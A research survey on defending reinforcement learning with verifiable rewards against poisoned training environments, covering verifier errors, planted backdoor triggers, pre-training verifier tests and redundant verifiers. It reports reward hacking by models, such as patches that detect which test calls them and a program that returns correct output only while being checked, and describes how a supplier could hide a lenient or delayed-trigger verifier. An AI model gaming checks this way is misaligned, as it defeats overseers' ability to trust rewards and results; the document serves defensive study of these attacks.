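# Defenses against poisoned reinforcement learning environments: redundant verifiers, held-out checks and reward anomaly detection

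## What is a poisoned training environment, and what must a defense detect?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards decided by an automated check rather than a human rating. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, and a program or second model, called the verifier, scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An environment is the task plus everything packaged with it, which usually includes the reference answers, the scoring code and whatever the policy needs to work on the task, such as a code repository, a mock website or a set of tools. A poisoned environment is one that an attacker has deliberately altered so that training on it teaches a behavior the attacker wants.

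Developers buy or download many of their environments, which gives attackers a chance to poison them. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a market of specialized startups, older data-labeling firms such as Mercor and Surge, software companies that build environments around their own products, and the labs' in-house teams. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Interviewees called quality control at that scale the main bottleneck.

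Ordinary mistakes do get through. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, which record the changes made to a code repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen models use such leaks to cheat by looking up later versions of the code. These leaks are accidental, but a buyer who overlooks a leaked solution might well overlook a planted flaw too.

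### One training step

Most RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one step into sampling, scoring, normalizing and updating. The policy first makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. The verifier gives each rollout a reward *r*, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage *A*, which measures how the rollout did against the rest of its group:

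*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of *A*.

If a group of eight rollouts on a math problem has two right answers and six wrong ones, a correct verifier gives a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, three rollouts get a reward of 1, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.48. All three accepted answers then get an advantage of +1.29, and the five remaining wrong ones get −0.77. Training now makes the accepted wrong answer more likely and rewards the right answers less than it would with a correct verifier.

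The same mistake has a larger effect on a harder problem. If all eight answers are wrong, a correct verifier gives eight zeros, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. All of the group's training signal then comes from the false reward, and the wrong answer's advantage is larger than any right answer received in the easier case.

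Variants of GRPO change the size of this effect but not its direction. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the difference between the three versions to their handling of the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it. If a wrong answer is the only one accepted in a group of eight, its advantage would be +0.875 instead of +2.65, by the arithmetic in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal, so it would discard a group of eight failures, but one false acceptance makes the rewards unequal and the group stays in.

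A model can also learn unwanted behavior when every reward is correct. GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so the update gives every word in it the same weight. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this in decentralized training, where separate parties contribute rollouts to a shared run. The attacker inserts a malicious string into the reasoning of an otherwise correct response. The verifier rewards the correct answer, and the update reinforces the string along with it. Although this attack targets the rollouts and not the environment, a defense against poisoned environments has to detect both wrong rewards and correct rewards for responses that contain unwanted content.

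### How verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on verifier errors, divides verifiers into three families. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and compare it with a reference, using string rules, numeric tolerance or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run the response, for example by running a program against unit tests or checking a proof with the proof assistant Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response.

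Any verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive rewards a wrong response, and a false negative rejects a correct one. Rule-based answer checkers in mathematics mostly reject too much. In the figures Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99 percent of the answers these checkers accept are right, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of correct answers. Unit tests tend to accept too much. The original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, pass 15.3 percent of the sampled programs that a longer test suite rejects, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Model judges also tend to accept too much, with exceptions. One reward model accepted only 2 percent of bad responses but rejected 39.2 percent of good ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on which type of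 verifier it is.

A single number combines both error rates:

*J* = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A verifier rewards a correct response with probability one minus its false-negative rate, and a wrong response with probability equal to its false-positive rate. *J* is the first probability minus the second. Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, anything that raises all rewards equally cancels out, and the model learns only from the difference. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language-model judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6 percent and a false-negative rate of 16.2 percent, so its *J* was about 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems had no false positives and a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent, for a *J* of about 0.90.

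In Rad and colleagues' model of training, the share of wrong answers shrinks whenever *J* is above zero, drifts when *J* is zero, and grows until it takes over when *J* is negative. They then trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and the switch from learning to unlearning came at *J* = 0 as predicted. In this account, a mediocre verifier mostly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi add that random errors also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. False positives did more harm than false negatives in Rad and colleagues' experiment. At *J* = 0.3, their model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

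### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

All of this assumes that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend at most on whether the response is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

Suppose a verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers. If it accepts them at random, they have nothing in common, and their effects on the policy mostly average out over many groups. If it accepts exactly the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, each one pushes the policy toward that phrase. The phrase becomes more common, so the verifier accepts more wrong answers and its false-positive rate rises. The 5 percent rate and the favorable *J* that went with it applied to the policy before training.

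Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a verifier they had modified to accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by a made-up output, and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly opened with it and then did the sum properly, and accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent.

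They measure the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. If it is positive, the behavior spreads while accuracy stalls. If it is negative, training collapses when the trigger is common at the start, but rare triggers tend to die out. The error rate alone can be misleading. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained a worse model.

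The researchers wrote these faulty rules to imitate accidental flaws, and they measured harm by arithmetic accuracy. An attacker would prefer a planted behavior that leaves the answers correct, because one that wrecks arithmetic is easy to notice. In one experiment, the researchers alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect one on every second step prevented accuracy from collapsing, but in most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

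### What an attacker can change

The most direct option is to alter the scoring code so that it accepts responses with a chosen feature, much as in the "python" experiment. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes an older analogue in game-playing systems, a backdoor that sits in a component of the training software and survives complete retraining of the model. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only in the presence of a particular input, called the trigger.

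An attacker can also leave the grading code alone and weaken the tests or falsify the reference answers it compares against. Honest mistakes are common, so a developer who finds a bad answer has little reason to suspect sabotage. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11 percent for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the task text. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoning about 2 percent of the training data and leaving the verifier untouched. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO with rule-based rewards is essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preference labels. That robustness does not extend to poisoned tasks, since tasks also come from outside.

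Finally, the attacker can change how the environment behaves, through a tool's replies or the contents of a web page, and leave every reward correct. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026), the policy could call an attacker-controlled tool that always returned the right answer. Calling it earned reward, so ordinary training reinforced the habit, and the rate of calls rose from at most 0.2 percent to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training. However, Zhang had first planted the habit with poisoned fine-tuning examples, so the environment did not create it alone. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned the environment by hiding instructions in tools and web pages, but the victim model learned by imitating recorded sessions, not by reinforcement. In classical reinforcement learning, without language models, *Fox in the Henhouse* reports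 peak attack success above 90 percent with 3 percent of the data corrupted, using only legitimate interactions with a third party's agent. These studies show the parts of the attack separately, but none shows the complete attack on a language model in RLVR.

The changes a defense can detect depend on what it examines. The table shows what is detectable in principle. A held-out gold evaluation is a trusted test that never feeds into the reward, and a provenance manifest is a signed record of where each part of an environment came from.

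| Defense | Scoring code altered | Tests or answers altered | Task text altered | Environment behavior altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the verifier before use | Yes | Yes, with trusted solutions | No | No |
| Second, independent verifier | Yes | If it has its own tests and answers | No | No |
| Comparing different kinds of verifier | Yes | If one does not rely on the altered material | If a judge reads the whole response | If a judge reads the tool calls |
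| Held-out gold evaluation | If accuracy suffers | If accuracy suffers | If it includes the trigger | If it includes the trigger |
| Reward statistics | If scores look unusual | If scores look unusual | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
| Audit of sampled tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the auditor runs the environment |
| Tracing a behavior to its source | Once someone notices it | Once someone notices it | Once someone notices it | Once someone notices it |
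| Provenance manifest | If altered after signing | If altered after signing | If altered after signing | Not for live outside services |

Verifier tests and second verifiers check only rewards, so they cannot detect poisoning that leaves every reward correct. A manifest can reveal that an intruder changed a file after the supplier signed it, but it cannot reveal poisoning by a dishonest supplier, who will sign the poisoned version.

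Every "yes" also assumes a static attacker, who prepares the poison without considering the defenses. An adaptive attacker knows which defenses are in use and designs around them. For example, if the developer tests the verifier on a fixed set of wrong answers, the attacker can rig the verifier to reject them all and accept a wrong answer only when a rare string appears.

Research on accidental flaws suggests how much this matters. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a model judge to reject short strings that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, but a fresh search against the hardened judges still found strings with false-positive rates of 8.75 to 31 percent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a better result. One model searches for exploits, another patches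 the verifier, and the patched verifier also better resists attackers who know how it works. But the paper assumes that the verifier's author is honest and the attacker is the model attempting the task, whereas a malicious supplier writes the verifier.

### What the existing research covers

Gupta and Joshi's survey is the broadest account of this literature. It covers 58 studies, published up to September 2026, that measure, analyze or try to reduce errors in automatically computed rewards. Its main finding is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, which explains some results that seemed to conflict. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40 percent of questions were flipped, against 76 percent with clean rewards. In another, the judge wrongly rewarded stock opening phrases, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs turned into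 the words "Thought Process:". Unlike the flipped rewards, the judge's error gave the policy something it could learn to reproduce.

Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defense against exploitable false positives in actual reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. The survey found audits of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with tools, but no training studies of such agents.

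Gupta and Joshi's survey covers accidental errors rather than deliberate poisoning. It lists four places where errors enter: the reference labels, the extraction of answers, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the verifier. An attacker who alters scoring code, tests or answers can introduce errors in the same places. But an attacker who changes only the task text or the environment's behavior can leave the verifier free of error, so the survey's framework would have no verifier error to measure.

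Some of the evidence from accidental errors should still apply to planted ones. A false positive produces the same weight update whether it came from carelessness or malice, so there is no reason to expect planted ones to spread less. They may spread more, because an attacker can write the trigger into the task text, where the policy meets it at every attempt. With an accidental flaw, the policy has to find the trigger by chance, and sometimes it never does. In one experiment, researchers built eight biases into a judge, and the policy never exploited two of them. Success rates against accidental errors also probably overstate how well a defense would work against an attacker, since nobody chose those errors with the defense in mind.

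## Can tests before training show that a verifier accepts wrong answers?

A developer can test a verifier before training by giving it responses already known to be right or wrong. If the verifier rewards a wrong one, the developer has proof of a false positive and can repair or refuse the environment. A verifier that passes may still reward a wrong response that nobody tried. More tests make an accidental flaw harder to miss, but a malicious supplier can work out what the tests leave out and put the flaw there. The evidence on these tests comes from accidental flaws and researchers' imitations of them, so it shows how well the tests work only when nobody is trying to beat them.

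### An admission procedure

No single source prescribes a complete procedure for admitting an environment to training, but researchers and benchmark maintainers use all of the following steps.

1. Run the reference solution, which is a solution known to be correct. The verifier must accept it.
2. Submit an empty response and several malformed ones. The verifier must reject them, and must do so by reaching a verdict, not by crashing.
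3. Submit correct solutions written in other ways. The verifier must accept them too.
4. Submit mutants, which are copies of the reference solution with one deliberate fault each. The verifier must reject them.
5. Tell a model to earn the reward without doing the task.
6. Run each successful attack alongside the reference solution, and count it as an exploit only if the two behave differently.
7. Repair the verifier, repeat the earlier steps on the repaired version, and continue until the attacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out.

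Parts of the first two steps are already routine. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write tasks for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, requires two checks: the reference solution must pass, and an attempt that does nothing must fail. Terminal-Bench's *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* advises task writers to watch real attempts by models. The two required checks catch a verifier that is broken outright, but a verifier can pass both and still accept almost any wrong answer that isn't blank.

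### Mutants and rewritten answers

For about fifty years, software engineers have measured how good a set of tests is by the share of mutants it rejects. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. Developers also use its correctness check as a training reward. The researchers made 10,303 mutants of correct programs for 188 problems and found inputs that proved 7,384 of the mutants faulty. The official check accepted 16.9 percent of those faulty mutants.

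The check missed 8.7 percent of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 78.6 percent of faults in numerical precision. It accepts any output within a fixed tolerance of the correct value, and for some problems the tolerance is far larger than the outputs. In one case the correct values average 2.5 millionths and the check allows an error of one hundredth, so a program that returns only zeros passes.

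More random inputs would not have helped, because the official inputs all lie between 0 and 1. A program that omits the step for handling negative numbers gives the right result for any input in that range. Du and colleagues instead chose two inputs per problem, which caught 98.0 percent of the faults, compared with 83.1 percent for the five official inputs. On faults not used to choose the inputs, the rate was 94.8 percent.

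A mutant sometimes behaves exactly like the original program, and then the verifier is right to accept it, so Du and colleagues counted only mutants for which they had a failing input. Tests can also be too strict. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published recipe for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, it rejected correct programs 107 times. Its most extreme inputs magnified the small rounding differences that two correct programs may have.

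Mutants of ordinary software fixes work the same way. In an example from *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a model's fix changes eleven lines of code, and the researchers derive eight faulty variants from it. A shallow test that confirms only that the reported error is gone catches at most one of them.

A developer can test a checker that compares final answers with a reference by giving it rewritten versions of the reference answer. Adding a period leaves the answer correct and adding 1 makes it wrong, so nobody has to label the test cases. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from four answer checkers this way. The checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the correct rewrites, and many of the rejections were caused only by a final period or a line break.

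Three of the four checkers rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected all such answers when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. A developer who tested only small numbers would have measured a false-positive rate of zero. This tolerance was an honest design choice in a reference implementation. But a malicious supplier could use one like it to hide a flaw, because it looks reasonable in the code and fails only on large numbers.

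### Comparing a loose verifier with a strict one

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used fuzzing to compare deliberately buggy verifiers with stricter versions on the same generated responses. Wherever the buggy version accepted a response that the strict one rejected, there was probably something to repair. The buggy verifiers accepted 83.2 percent of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9 percent of wrong tool calls and 55.7 percent of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none.

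Ray wrote both versions and the generator, so these rates mostly reflect which bugs Ray chose, and Ray warns that the strict verifiers' zero false positives apply only to the generated cases. The effect of each repair is more useful to know. The arithmetic verifier originally took the first number it found and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of these, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For tool calls, the largest gain came from checking the values of the arguments, which cut false positives from 374 to 187 out of 500. For programs, refusing to count printed text as a result cut false positives from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests removed the rest.

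Such bugs are also easy to find. In Ray's experiments, a simple search through a fixed pool of response templates, guided only by the reward, found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials.

Ray then ran existing open-source checkers on some of the same cases. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Neither checker rejected any of the 40 correct answers, so the stricter checker's narrower range of formats did no harm on this set. In training, however, a policy that wrote correct answers in a format the checker couldn't read would get no reward for them.

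A third checker, for structured data, failed to read any of the 80 wrong tool calls it was given, so it accepted none of them. Xin found the same problem in one of the answer checkers, which gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of correct rewrites. A developer who counts a crash as a rejection will overrate the verifier, so the test records need to list crashes and rejections separately.

### Testing verifiers for agents

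An agent's response is a sequence of actions, so realistic wrong versions are harder to generate. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Gaia2*, which presents a benchmark where agents operate simulated phone apps. Their verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference sequence. They tested it by altering the reference sequences in ways they knew would keep them correct or make them wrong, and checked that the verdicts matched.

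They found these tests quick to run, but wrote that the tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered sequences may not resemble anything an agent would do. So they also labeled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier agreed with the labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model that judged whole attempts by itself agreed with the labels only 72 percent of the time, and barely half of the attempts it accepted were correct.

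An earlier version of the verifier had a flaw that showed up only during reinforcement learning. The policy learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated strings of code. These confused the language model that compared the wording of messages, so the verifier accepted answers with no meaningful content. Froger and colleagues fixed this by adding a check on message style.

### Letting a model search for exploits

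Mutants imitate mistakes, but a policy in training may find shortcuts that no honest programmer would write. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models look for such shortcuts in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the model a real bug report to fix with a patch, a change to the code that the project's tests then accept or reject. The attacking model saw the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it was told not to reproduce, and could propose up to three patches per task.

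Rajan ran the patches and compared the text of each passing patch to the reference. If the texts differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both versions. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the bug report describes |
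|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt, average of three runs | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the exploits were blatant. One patch returned the same text regardless of its input. Another checked which function had called it and changed its behavior only in two particular tests.

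The comparison with the reference patch is needed because many apparent attacks are correct solutions. Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only rewritten the reference fix. Without the comparison, Rajan would have reported 28.6 percent of tasks as hackable instead of 22.4 percent. The problem was worse when the attacker could not see the reference patch. In that setting, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches matched it. When a bug has a small fix, the easiest way to pass the tests is to fix the bug. Each correct fix counted as an attack would be a false alarm for a developer screening suppliers.

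A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid alternative, so the last column of the table gives a stricter count. The sample is also narrow, with tasks from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 code repositories.

Rajan next looked for wrong patches in data already used to train a model. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, had fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts that they had kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of them. In 19.4 percent, the patch behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the task, and a model that reviewed these judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model's review put the range at 6.4 to 10.5 percent. In R2E-Gym, another public training set, the rate was 5.4 percent of 485 attempts. No person labeled any of these cases. Models learned from both sets by imitation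 rather than reinforcement, but the tests, like a reward, determined which attempts they learned from.

One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens, and it still passed the tests. Nothing suggests that anyone planted it, but it shows that insecure code can pass an ordinary test suite and enter training data without tampering.

Attacks and mutants find different flaws. On Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters, an attacking agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then made mutants by spoiling the reference results for 40 tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the solutions were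 missing.

### Repairing the verifier

A repair can easily make a verifier worse. Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, but the reference patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9 percent), so adding those tests would have made the verifier reject correct work. A model judge was little help in spotting bad repairs. In one run it reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but when Rajan ran the new tests, only one was. Rajan later kept a new test only if the reference patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. He found such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B.

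In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated both attack and repair. They had found that 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, or 16 percent, could be exploited. Their method uses three models. A hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task, a fixer edits the verifier to block the successful attempt, and a solver then does the task honestly. The edit is kept only if the solver still passes.

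On KernelBench, this cut the success rate of attacks based on publicly known exploits from 62 percent to zero. But to save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a rerun of the reference solution. Some of the repairs blocked a standard function for loading custom graphics code, which honest solutions use but the reference does not. In one round the fixer identified the problem and narrowed the defense that caused it, but later rounds copied the broader version back from other tasks, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt in their evaluation. After Zhong and colleagues relaxed two of the defenses, the verifier accepted 98 percent of honest attempts by one model and 92 percent by another, and still blocked all the attacks.

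*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* improves on this loop. It first moves the verifier into a separate sandbox, an isolated workspace that receives only the listed output files, so the policy cannot tamper with the scoring code directly. Each repair must then pass a review, a replay of earlier correct solutions and a new honest attempt. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened the verifiers for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at an average cost of about $1.45 per task. Stronger models then attacked the hardened verifiers. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

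| State of the tasks | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's source code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Verifier in a separate sandbox | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The separate sandbox provided most of the protection against known exploits, many of which replace the programs that the verifier relies on. It made almost no difference against an attacker who could read the source code. The repairs lowered that attacker's success rate, but only to 63.1 percent. When the hardening model did not have the source code, the attacker still succeeded in 91.2 percent of attempts after hardening. Without the checks on repairs, the success rate of honest attempts fell to 71.2 percent.

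### What a clean result leaves open

A hackability rate depends on the attacking model as much as on the tasks. Rajan's rate more than doubled when a newer model made the attacks, and future models may hack tasks that current ones cannot. Even after maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 23 of the 100 tasks that Rajan sampled.

Models also favor different exploits. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) hid copies of the solutions and tests inside 89 tasks and recorded every attempt to open them. This gives a lower bound on cheating, because other exploits go unrecorded. They also ran four models on a second benchmark, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by cheating. Of those four, GLM-5.2 opened the hidden files most often but cheated least often on the second benchmark.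 If only one model is used to attack a verifier, the test may therefore miss flaws that the model tends not to exploit.

Whether tests reveal a flaw also depends on which responses they try. If a flaw affects a fraction *p* of the responses that a developer might try, then *n* independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a flaw that affects one response in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent after a thousand tests and 5 percent after three thousand. But an attacker can make *p* practically zero, for example by making the verifier accept wrong answers only when they contain one particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so random testing almost certainly won't find the right one.

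The policy won't find a trigger that rare by chance either, so the attacker has to lead the policy to it, most easily through the task text. The developer can therefore test the verifier better with wrong answers that copy phrases from the supplier's tasks, because these are much more likely to contain the trigger than wrong answers from a general collection.

The flaw can also depend on something outside the response. Scoring code can read the date, the machine's name, the number of responses it has scored or whether it has internet access. A supplier who expects tests before training could write a verifier that is strict for its first ten thousand responses and lenient afterward. There is no published example of a supplier doing this, but models already use the same trick against verifiers. In one KernelBench attack, the submitted program gave correct results while the verifier checked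 them, then returned zeros, which take little time to compute, while the verifier measured its speed.

A dishonest supplier can also undermine the comparison with the reference solution, because the supplier usually provides the reference. If the supplier falsifies the reference and the tests together, the reference passes and correct solutions look like exploits. References can also be wrong by accident. In 15 of the training attempts that Rajan examined, the model's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. If the developer has no reason to trust the supplier, someone independent needs to solve at least a sample of the tasks.

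These tests also don't help when the rewards are correct and the poison is elsewhere. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a malicious simulator that plants a backdoor in game-playing and robot-control policies without altering or even observing their rewards. A verifier can also score the result correctly but ignore harmful side effects.

### Testing under training conditions

The best defense against a verifier that works correctly only during tests is to make the tests look like training. The developer can run them in the same sandbox as the real rollouts, with the same machine names, clock, network access and number of simultaneous requests. Test responses can go through the same queue as rollouts, in the same format. It also helps to score some responses a second time, with a different date or after a few thousand other responses, and to investigate any verdict that changes.

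The developer should generate new test responses for each delivery, because a supplier can learn a fixed set from the environments that the developer sends back. This takes fairly little work with the methods of Xin and of Du and colleagues, in which programs produce the test cases by fixed rules. But those rules cover only known kinds of fault, so an adaptive attacker can choose a different kind.

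Reading a verifier's code can reveal some flaws that test inputs miss. On one KernelBench task, an attacking model that could read the verifier's source discovered that it could slow down the reference program, which made its own program appear 93,862 times faster. None of 49 attempts without the source found this. A condition that depends on the date or a secret string is also hard to find by trial, but it may be obvious in the code unless the supplier has disguised it. Developers therefore have good reason to give the attacking model the source and to refuse scoring code that nobody can follow. But they can inspect only the code they receive. If the verifier calls the supplier's server, the supplier can change the scoring at any time.

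Testing also has to continue during training, because the policy's responses change as it learns. The policy in the Gaia2 case, for example, developed its exploit during training. The developer can mix known wrong answers into the rollouts and exclude their rewards from the updates. If the verifier starts to accept them, the developer can pause the environment and then decide whether to repair it. The developer can also use the latest version of the policy as the attacker. Zhong and colleagues expect an attacker from the same generation as the policy to find most of the exploits the policy would find, because the two models have similar training and abilities.

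That argument applies to flaws that the policy discovers, but a supplier may plant a trigger that neither model would find. The evidence for testing during training is also thin. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* leaves combining its loop with live reinforcement learning to future work, and its attack success rates come from models instructed to cheat, not from policies that learned to cheat.

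## Does a second, independently written verifier fail on different inputs?

Tests before training cover only the responses that somebody thought to try. A developer can also write a second verifier for the same tasks and compare its verdict with that of the supplier's verifier on every rollout. If the verdicts differ, one of the verifiers is wrong. Nobody has to guess the trigger in advance, because the policy's own responses are the test inputs.

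However, comparing two verifiers does not reveal a mistake that both make. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs share mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Those experiments all covered accidental errors in ordinary programs, not planted flaws or verifiers used in training. A planted flaw in scoring code should be easier to expose than a shared accidental error, but only if the second verifier's writers avoid using most of what the supplier delivered.

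### N-version programming

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams implement the same specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and takes the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each input. Before admitting a program, the researchers ran it on a different set of 200 random inputs, so that a common test would not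 remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repetition.

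Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when precision is limited. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They thought some parts of a problem might be hard for everyone, and the students named much the same parts as the hardest.

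Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said it tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Extra versions can still be useful when that hypothesis is false. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

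### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is *d*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives the overall rate of joint failure:

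E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

E[*d*] is the average failure rate, so (E[*d*])² would be the joint failure rate if the verifiers failed independently. The variance, Var(*d*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is positive unless every input is equally hard, so in any realistic problem joint failures are more common than independence would imply.

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each causing half of all programs to fail, and the other 99 percent cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of 0.005² = 0.000025, or one input in 40,000. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or one input in 400. The independence estimate is too low by a factor of 100, even though the programmers never communicated. Once one program has failed, the input must belong to the hard 1 percent,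 so the other program fails with probability 0.5 instead of 0.005.

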